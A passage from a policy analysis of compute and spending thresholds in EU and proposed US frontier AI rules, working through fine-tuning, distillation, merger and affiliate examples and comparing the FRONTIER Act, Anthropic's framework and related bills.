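One-third is a fairly high threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos derived a figure of 15 per cent for a different question, whether fine-tuning should count at all. They used a scaling law in which a model's prediction error is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.15. Under that law, 14.4 per cent more compute lowers the error by 2 per cent, about the smallest improvement they consider statistically reliable, and one-third more compute lowers it by about 4.2 per cent. An outsider can therefore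 measurably improve a model without becoming the provider.

A relative rule also treats outsiders very unequally. Someone who adds 3 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 10^26 is below the one-third threshold and has none of a provider's duties, while a developer that trains its own model from scratch with 1.1 × 10^25 has all of them. The Commission defends the ratio by correctly noting that the same change takes more compute on a bigger model, but the first firm has still used nearly three times as much compute, and on a much stronger model.

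A modified model can exceed 10^25 operations without either the original provider or the modifier having to notify the Commission. Suppose a provider releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, and an unrelated firm modifies it using another 2.7 × 10^24. The total is 1.17 × 10^25, above the threshold. But the second firm added only 30 per cent of the original compute, less than the one-third that would make it the provider under the rule of thumb, and the first firm didn't do the modification. This can happen with any original between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25, because adding a third to the lower figure gives exactly 10^25, and the total can reach about 1.33 × 10^25. The Commission could still find the change significant, since one-third is only an indication.

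### Two merging firms below the threshold

Suppose firm M has a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, firm N has one trained with 7 × 10^24, and the two firms merge into a single provider. Each model is already subject to the lighter duties, and neither is presumed to pose systemic risk. Whether that changes depends on what the merged firm does with the models.

| The merged firm's choice | Operations that count | Presumed systemic risk? |
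|---|---|---|
| Keep both models | 6 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24, separately | No |
| Average the two sets of weights | 1.3 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Train M's model with 3.5 × 10^24 more | 9.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Train N's model with 3.5 × 10^24 more | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Distil both into a new model, with a run of 8 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 plus private synthetic data | Only if the data takes more than 2 × 10^24 |

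If the firm keeps the models separate, the result is the same as in California, because both laws count each model's compute separately. If it combines the weights, SB 53 leaves unclear whether both original runs count, but the Commission includes all the compute that went into the weights being combined, so the total is 1.3 × 10^25.

That could be harsh, since the averaged model would probably perform badly. The merged firm could probably win its case by showing the Commission the model's test scores, but it would have to meet the full duties in the meantime if it put the model on the market.

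The same 3.5 × 10^24 operations would bring M's model to just under the threshold and N's to just over it. If the two extended models would be about equally good, the merged firm can extend M's and take on no further obligations. The one-third rule doesn't help with N's model, because the merged firm is now its provider and both the original training and the extension count.

Distillation gives firms the most room to stay under the threshold, but less than the exemption for parent models suggests. Training passes text forward through the network and then works backward to correct the weights, and the forward pass takes about a third of the arithmetic. Suppose the new model's own run takes 3 × 10^24 operations and all its text comes from a private teacher of the same size. Generating that text once takes about 10^24 operations, for a total of 4 × 10^24. If the firm generates ten samples for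 each one it keeps, generation takes 10^25 operations, and the total of 1.3 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold.

If a merged firm wants the sum of the two runs, as assumed earlier, it would prefer to train a new shared model with 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Stopping at 10^25 would cost it only about $400,000 at the assumed price. Evaluating a model and managing its risks could easily cost more, so the merger gives the firm a reason to limit training that neither M nor N had alone. Rebuttal is better if the firm expects the Commission to decide quickly.

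### Techniques that weaken a compute threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos published their analysis of legal loopholes before the Commission issued its guidelines. They examine four ways to get more ability from the same training compute and propose a legal remedy for each.

| Technique | Their remedy | The Commission's position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it above 15 per cent of the original compute (proposed for the United States) | The provider counts all of it |
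| Reusing a trained model as a teacher | Cover every student of a teacher above the threshold, or lower the threshold about tenfold | The teacher's training doesn't count, but generating private data does |
| Expanding a trained model with new weights | Lower the threshold to 5 × 10^24, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious | The original training counts, with no adjustment for the saving |
| Using more compute for each answer | Convert the excess into training compute and add it | It doesn't count |

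The guidelines settle the simplest cases by counting the compute behind the original weights, so a developer can no longer argue that expanding a small model starts a new count. But Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that expansion saves between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute needed to train a model of the same quality from scratch. With a saving of 40 per cent, a model that would have taken 1.5 × 10^25 operations from scratch could stay under 10^25. Their lower threshold of 5 × 10^24 would cover M's model as soon as the merged firm expanded it.

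The bigger problem is that a developer could train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a smaller model that learned from it. Pistillo and Villalobos would cover the student because of its teacher. The Commission's counting rule does not, which leaves designation as the main safeguard. The act might also cover the teacher itself, because the Commission regards a model as on the market if a firm uses it internally for processes essential to a product it provides to others. But the act excludes models used only for research and development before release, so a developer would have a serious counterargument.

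Lowering the threshold tenfold for student models seems too blunt. The tenfold figure is an upper estimate, and Pistillo and Villalobos base it partly on how much smaller students are than their teachers, which isn't the same as how much less compute they need. In the one comparison they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute. That would justify an EU threshold of 4 × 10^24, rather than the 10^24 that a tenfold cut gives. Because distillation is common, a threshold of 10^24 would cover many ordinary small models. Covering students whose teacher is above the threshold is more precise, provided the regulator can find out which teacher a developer used.

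Compute used to generate answers is the hardest kind to count towards a training threshold. A model can try many solutions to a problem and keep the best, and Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can replace about 99 per cent of the training compute. They propose that regulators convert one into the other, at a rate that varies by task and is different for mathematics and coding. The developer can also change the amount of compute per answer at any time after release, so a total fixed before training can't capture it. Pistillo and Villalobos add that avoiding the law this way may not be worthwhile, because every answer then costs more.

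Erben and colleagues see the same trend. They conclude that compute used before release predicts a model's ability less well than it used to, but they still prefer it to the alternatives.

### How the Commission has used its powers

No provider is publicly known to have rebutted the presumption, disputed its status, or had a model below 10^25 operations designated. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page that explains how to submit notifications and requests for reassessment, does not name anyone who has made one. The lack of names is weak evidence that there have been no disputes, because the Commission keeps the information it receives confidential. The Commission could make decisions on individual models from August 2025, but could not fine anyone for another year.

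The threshold also seems to be unchanged. Parliament and the member states amended the AI Act in 2026, but *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists no change to the compute threshold. The summary dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one passage and July 2026 in another, but the guidelines themselves are dated 18 July 2025. There is no sign of a later version, and the summary gives the same figure of 10^23 for general-purpose models.

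The Commission has raised that lower figure once. The draft guidelines proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and the Commission changed it because it decided that several of the small models behind the draft were research projects by academics and non-profits, which it did not want to cover.

There are arguments for both raising and lowering the main threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, so the threshold roughly met that aim then. Epoch AI's projection for 10^26 implies that 10^25 now covers many more than 20, so the Commission would have to raise the threshold to still meet that aim. The act's definition of high-impact capabilities also supports raising it, since the definition compares each model with the best of its time and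 not with a fixed level of danger. Steady gains in algorithmic efficiency are a reason to lower it. A higher threshold would free the merged firm in the example from the presumption, and the Commission would have to find capable models below the threshold one by one, through designation.

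## Proposed US federal thresholds: spending triggers and longer look-back periods

The European Commission can change its 10^25 threshold without a new law, but the United States has no federal threshold because Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI. Two detailed proposals appeared in the summer of 2026, and both add a test that the state laws lack, based on how much a developer spends on AI.

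The first proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors wanted a developer's duties to depend on its size. The second is a framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June as a proposal to governments. As a policy document, it leaves open some details that a statute would have to settle.

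### The two designs clause by clause

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Money tests | Revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | AI revenue above $500 million or AI research and development above $1 billion |
| Period | The preceding 36 months, measured again on the first day of each month | A year, of no stated kind |
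| Higher tier | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, over the same period | None |
| Developer above the compute threshold only | Basic duties | No duties |
| Whose money counts | The developer's and its affiliates' | Not stated |
| Changes to the thresholds | An official may raise them | An agency reviews them at least once a year |

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, sorts developers into three tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations. Frontier developers must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, register with the Commerce Department and pay a fee. A very large one must hire a verification organisation licensed by the department, which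 judges whether the developer's safety measures are adequate and reports at least every six months.

Anthropic's framework has a single tier. A developer that exceeds the compute threshold and either financial threshold must meet every requirement. A developer below both financial thresholds has no obligations under the framework, even if its model took 10^27 operations to train.

The FRONTIER Act also penalizes ongoing violations much more heavily than California does. Both set a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, but the Act counts each day as a separate violation, so ignoring one duty for a year could cost $365 million. The fine applies to small frontier developers as well as large ones, so a firm that crossed the compute threshold could not treat fines as a cheap substitute for compliance.

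The bill defines AI development spending as the amounts a company pays or incurs to develop, train, fine-tune, modify, secure or evaluate AI, whether its accounts record them as an immediate expense or spread them over several years. If a developer buys $600 million of chips for training, the whole $600 million counts at once, although its accounts might spread the cost over five years. Renting the same chips for $120 million a year would add only $360 million over 36 months, so a developer can still reduce the spending that counts in that period by renting instead of buying.

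Spending on security and evaluation also counts toward the total. A developer with a 36-month total of $990 million would become a large frontier developer by spending another $10 million on protecting its weights. Few firms would cut security for that reason, but the bill could avoid the problem by excluding both kinds of spending.

### "Both" against "either"

A firm escapes the FRONTIER Act's large tier by falling below any one of its thresholds, whereas a firm above the compute threshold in Anthropic's framework escapes only by falling below both financial thresholds. The US chip export rules of 2022 and 2023 differed in a similar way, since Nvidia could comply with the 2022 rule by lowering link speed alone.

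Each of the following hypothetical developers has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, earns all of its revenue from AI, and has the same figures every year.

| Developer | Revenue a year | AI spending a year | California | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No product yet | $0 | $1.2 billion | Basic duties | Basic duties | All duties |
| High spending, low sales | $20 million | $400 million | Basic duties | Large | No duties |
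| Low spending, high sales | $600 million | $150 million | Full duties | Basic duties | All duties |

A laboratory with no product is the clearest case for a spending trigger. Investors may give it billions of dollars to train models, but a revenue test would treat it like a small start-up. The FRONTIER Act misses this laboratory because it covers only developers with at least $50 million in revenue over three years, or just under $17 million a year. Any developer with ordinary sales would meet that minimum, so it exempts only developers that spend a billion dollars and sell almost nothing, and they can afford an auditor.

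xAI shows the effect on a real company. A stand-alone xAI would probably have fallen below California's revenue threshold in 2025, but its $12.7 billion of capital spending would have put it in the FRONTIER Act's large tier and very probably under Anthropic's framework. The very large tier, however, also requires more than $5 billion of revenue over 36 months, which a stand-alone xAI would not have had. The act would then have spared it the licensed verifiers until its sales caught up. The real xAI passes this test easily, because its group took in about $43 billion from 2023 to 2025.

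The third developer in the table falls outside the FRONTIER Act's large tier because it spends little on training. Excluding it may be right if the aim is to regulate the firms doing the most research, but looks wrong if a widely used model is dangerous regardless of what it cost to develop.

### A 36-month window against a calendar year

Under California's calendar-year test, a frontier developer on track for $505 million in annual revenue could postpone a $10 million sale from December to January and keep its lighter duties for another twelve months. The same delay would gain it about a month under the FRONTIER Act, which uses monthly calculations.

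Past spending stays in the total for three years, which also makes it harder to leave a tier. Suppose a firm has spent $290 million, $360 million and $450 million in the last three years, a total of $1.1 billion. If it cuts its spending by a third, to $300 million a year, its 36-month total stays above $1 billion for another two years and four months. A single-year test would reflect the cut the next January.

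The 36-month window is stricter for steady spenders than for the fastest-growing laboratories. A firm with steady spending reaches the $1 billion limit by spending about $333 million a year, a third of the figure in Anthropic's framework. A firm whose spending quadruples every year reaches it when its latest year comes to about $762 million, because the two earlier years add little. However, a firm growing that fast will not stay below the limit for long.

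With monthly measurement, a developer can qualify as large at any point in the year. The FRONTIER Act gives a developer 90 days after it first qualifies to have a framework and an auditor in place and to register, while California has no such period.

### Firms A and B under both designs

Suppose firms A and B are the same as in the California example, except that all of their revenue now comes from AI. A again buys B on 15 July 2027. Over the last 36 months, A has spent $600 million on developing AI and B has spent $500 million. A now spends $250 million a year and B spends $200 million.

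| Test | Threshold | A | B | Merged firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER: compute of largest model | More than 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| FRONTIER: revenue, 36 months | More than $50 million | $900 million | $840 million | $1.74 billion |
| FRONTIER: AI spending, 36 months | At least $1 billion | $600 million | $500 million | $1.1 billion |
| Anthropic: compute of largest model | More than 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
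| Anthropic: AI revenue, one year | More than $500 million | $300 million | $280 million | $580 million |
| Anthropic: research and development, one year | More than $1 billion | $250 million | $200 million | $450 million |

The merged firm meets both of the FRONTIER Act's financial tests, but it isn't a frontier developer, so the act imposes no requirements on it. This remains true as long as none of its models uses more than 10^26 operations. If the firm wants a shared model of 1.6 × 10^26 operations, stopping at the threshold costs it about $15.2 million, as it would in California.

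Here too, the merger adds to the duties that come with crossing the threshold. Alone, A could spend $250 million a year indefinitely without exceeding $750 million over any 36 months, so it would owe only the basic duties if it trained a larger model. The merged firm would owe the large tier's duties, including a yearly audit that California does not require.

Anthropic's framework gives the opposite result. Neither firm owes anything before the deal, and the merged firm owes everything from closing, because it has 580 million dollars of AI revenue and both models are already above 10^25. Escaping through compute would mean replacing a planned run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations with one of 10^25. The preferred run is 16 times the threshold, and a run at the threshold costs $10 million at the assumed price, so the loss is

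10 × (16 ln 16 − 16 + 1) ≈ 294 million dollars.

No plausible compliance cost comes close to that. The firm could give up $80 million of yearly AI revenue, perhaps by selling a product line, but that would also cost far more than an evaluator's fee. The only other way to avoid the duties is to call off the merger. If the duties cost $10 million a year, they could stop a deal with little to gain, but hardly one between two companies with combined sales of $580 million.

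The closing date remains a problem under both designs. Like California's law, the FRONTIER Act doesn't specify whether a buyer must count what its new affiliate spent before the deal. Measuring the total "as of the first day of each calendar month" favours counting it, since the affiliates would be those the buyer has on that day. Under that reading, the merged firm would cross the threshold on 1 August 2027.

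Suppose instead that B's spending counts only from closing, and that A spent $150 million, $200 million and $250 million in the three years before the deal. The total reaches $1 billion in early December 2028, and the firm passes the threshold on 1 January 2029. The longer window removes the advantage of choosing a closing date, because delaying the deal by two weeks now postpones that date by a month at most, but it does not shorten the gap between the two readings.

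### Affiliates through an intermediary

The merged firm reaches $1.1 billion only if A and B count as affiliates, which is doubtful under the FRONTIER Act's wording. The Act defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another entity "through an intermediary". Unlike California's definition, it doesn't mention direct control.

Read literally, the act combines the spending of A and B if A buys B through a holding company but not if A buys B's shares directly, though the risk is the same either way. In a direct purchase, the firms' spending is counted separately, at $600 million and $500 million, so neither firm counts as large, even if one trains a frontier model.

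This is almost certainly a drafting mistake. The usual legal formula is "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries", and someone seems to have dropped the first half. A court might correct it, since nobody could want a definition that includes a grandchild company and leaves out the child. But a developer's lawyers would have the text on their side, and Congress could remove the doubt by adding the word "directly". (If B merged into A and ceased to exist, the problem would be smaller, because A would be the only company left.)

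The act's section on emergency orders treats combinations much more carefully. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would also bind the developer's successors and buyers. It would apply to any model made by fine-tuning the suspended one or "merging with another model", and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. These rules settle several questions that California leaves open about buyers of weights, merged models and distilled models. But they apply only after a danger has appeared, and the act has no similar rule for deciding whether a combined or distilled model passes 10^26 operations.

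Anthropic's framework has no affiliate rule. If a statute copied it word for word, A could buy B's shares, keep B as a separate company and argue that each earns less than $500 million. A competent drafter would add an affiliate rule, and its wording would decide whether the two companies' revenues are counted together.

### Thresholds that can only rise

An Under Secretary of Commerce could raise, but not lower, the FRONTIER Act's compute and dollar thresholds by regulation. The official would review the thresholds at least every two years, and any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

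The official must set thresholds that cover the models and developers whose activities pose catastrophic risk, taking account of inflation, cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Inflation and cheaper hardware are reasons to raise the thresholds, because smaller firms would otherwise exceed them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, because models can then gain dangerous abilities with less training. The official could note this in the review without acting on it.

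The restriction keeps an agency from extending federal control over small developers without a vote in Congress, and it reassures start-ups that only legislation can bring them under the rules. But a developer with an unusually efficient method could stay below 10^26 for years without trying to avoid the law.

Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least annually, and suggests that a capability test may eventually have to replace training compute. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, Anthropic called 10^26 operations an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall outside it. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* estimates that the 2026 criteria would cover only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta. The list may already be too short, since Cohere's 2026 revenue could be above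 or below $500 million.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Both designs still use a model's training compute as the first test. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law should focus mainly on the company. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

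Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that nobody can count training compute cleanly. They ask whether the total should include compute used to generate synthetic data, or a run that fails and restarts from an earlier point. Once models keep learning after release, the total may never be final. And if one model designs a better architecture for the next, the second model's total may leave out compute that contributed to its abilities. The European Commission has since settled the question about synthetic data, but states could answer such questions differently, putting the same model over the threshold in one state and under it in another. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to exploit these choices to stay just under a threshold. Regulators would respond by auditing training practices, which would cost both sides money without making anyone safer.

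They also argue that much of the risk does not come from any single model. A company may guard an important algorithm badly, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run hundreds of small models together as one system. In one of their examples, the danger comes from a developer combining a strong model that can act on its own but lacks dangerous biological knowledge with a weaker model that has such knowledge.

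A merger could create that combination immediately. If A made the first model and B the second, the merged firm would hold both, yet each would still fall below the threshold in every law that counts compute model by model. A company-level rule would at least require the firm to assess what it could do with both models together.

One argument for company-level triggers compares AI to banking and insurance, where regulators supervise the firm because its products change quickly and their safety depends on its internal controls. Drug regulators, by contrast, approve each product, which stays the same for years. The comparison with finance is apt because AI models change even faster than financial products. A company-level trigger should also need fewer revisions, because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do. A covered firm could also report on its activities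 at regular intervals, which avoids disputes over whether a modified model counts as a new one.

In one respect, Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause would do less than either federal design. Its $1 billion spending limit is high enough to exempt start-ups, but it would also exempt two medium-sized firms that merge. The merged firm spends $450 million a year, so it would have no obligations under the clause even if it trained a model using 1.6 × 10^26 operations.

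### Objections to a spending trigger

A developer could split its research budget among several companies so that none exceeds the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts can already look through a sham company or treat several companies as one employer under labour law, and that bank regulators use tests of common control. There are also so few frontier developers that an attempt to split one would be obvious. This is convincing for invented subsidiaries if the statute clearly defines an affiliate, which the FRONTIER Act does not.

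Moving costs between categories is a harder problem. A developer uses the same data centres and engineers to train models and to serve customers. If it spends $1.05 billion a year on AI development, it can fall below $1 billion by relabelling just 5 per cent of that as the cost of serving customers. Relabelling costs nothing and doesn't change any training run, so it resembles a French firm declaring 49 employees more than a firm that stops hiring. A second record may help, as payroll data did in France. American companies can claim a tax credit for research, and a firm that reports high research costs to the tax authority and low ones to the safety regulator would have to explain the difference.

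Partners can also hide spending without false accounting. Suppose a cloud company invests in a developer and sells it computing time worth $1.2 billion for $700 million. The developer pays or incurs only $700 million. Neither design includes a rule for valuing such a discount. A law could count the market price of the compute, but that would require the kind of estimate that made New York's original cost test easy for companies to influence.

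A company-level trigger could also catch big firms whose models pose little risk. A bank might spend $1 billion a year on fraud detection systems, and a phone maker might spend as much on small assistants that run on the handset. Governor Newsom's expert group raised a similar objection to company-wide thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause excludes the bank because it counts only spending on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks. The clause would probably include the phone maker, but both federal designs exclude that company through the compute gate if its models are small.

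The compute threshold that exempts the phone maker also lets the merged firm escape the FRONTIER Act. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25, as Anthropic proposes, would keep most of the protection for firms with small models while raising the merged firm's cost of staying below it about nineteenfold, from $15.2 million to $294 million. The law would then exclude start-ups mainly through the money tests. This seems a better compromise than dropping the compute threshold altogether, at least while the most dangerous models still need large training runs.

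A company rule could also miss the danger if cheap models became able to help someone build a biological weapon, because many firms far below $1 billion could make such models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this. They think that society would then have to invest heavily in defences, and that the largest developers would still need their own rules.

A threshold can also be based on the number of users. Ball's own draft statute sets one at 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over twelve months and including affiliates' users. If A had 15 million users and B had 12 million, merging could put them over the threshold. But each person is counted only once, so if 3 million people used both products, the merged firm would have 24 million users and stay under it. A user threshold also doesn't cover models that a developer keeps for its own use.

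### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. A spokesperson said the draft represents the proposals in the June framework, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), repeats the framework's coverage test but does not attribute the test's numbers to the draft. Given the spokesperson's statement, the draft probably keeps those numbers, but neither source confirms this.

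Most of the reactions Zvi Mowshowitz collected in his newsletter, thezvi, were hostile. Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thought it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in several ways. Two of the complaints concern who and what the law would cover.

Bullock found that the draft grants almost no rulemaking power, whereas the FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department a great deal. Without that power, only Congress could adjust the thresholds, although the June framework had asked for an annual review. If the compute threshold is 10^25, it would stay there while the technology changed, and developers could plan around it with confidence. The FRONTIER Act's official can at least raise a threshold that has become too low.

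The other complaint is about the state laws the draft would override. An AI policy commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes says the draft would replace almost all of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, objects that the draft covers fewer types of risk than existing state law. He also points out that under the June framework, overriding state law was acceptable only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals, and says the draft does not meet that condition.

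The draft's effect on coverage depends on whether it keeps the framework's thresholds. If it does, a start-up that trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, earned $100 million a year and spent $400 million a year would fall below both the revenue and spending thresholds. Such a company now has basic duties under California law. Under the draft it would have no federal duties, and its state duties would probably lapse along with the laws that impose them.

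The FRONTIER Act as introduced has a similar gap for smaller models. It forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. It defines a developer as anyone who builds or owns an AI model of any size, but its own duties start at 10^26. If California responded to the Claude disclosure by lowering its threshold to 10^25, the merged firm would become a large frontier developer there, with $580 million of revenue and two models above the new line. The federal act would probably stop California from enforcing the lower threshold, though the word "new" leaves some doubt about existing laws. A developer below 10^26 would then have no such duties in any state, which would make staying below that line more valuable than it is now.

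### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only less strict state laws, widen incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

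The first change would close the gap for smaller models, because California could lower its threshold and keep it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a section-by-section summary that Trahan released on 19 November and notes that no bill text had followed a week later. Without the text, it is unclear whether the rewrite corrects the affiliate definition or lets officials lower the thresholds.

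Some Republicans want to act sooner. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper report of 24 November, Obernolte hopes the House will pass the summer's AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The report says the bill would fund a federal centre for AI standards with $100 million a year. That description does not match the FRONTIER Act, so the bill is more likely the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft added a revenue threshold for its lowest tier, ordinary frontier developers. Neither California nor the FRONTIER Act has a revenue threshold for that tier.

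The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It would apply when training a system costs more than $100 million in computing at American cloud prices and the operator's revenue from that system was at least $500 million in the previous year. Revenue from other products would not count.

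Under the bill, the outcome for A and B would depend on whether they train one model or two. At the assumed price, a shared model of 1.6 × 10^26 operations costs $160 million. If it earned all $580 million of revenue, it would meet both tests after a full year of sales. Two separate models costing $80 million each and earning $300 million and $280 million would meet neither. The firm could also avoid the spending test by stopping the shared model's training at exactly $100 million. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, and wants Congress to pass it before the end of the year, but it was still in committee in late November. Lieu is also drafting a separate bill on testing and audits.

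Anthropic's draft had no public sponsor in November, when Baker Botts described it as an early, private text. A Utah bill with thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million died in the state senate after the White House objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers while President Trump remains in office. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects both parties to support some rules for frontier models but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.
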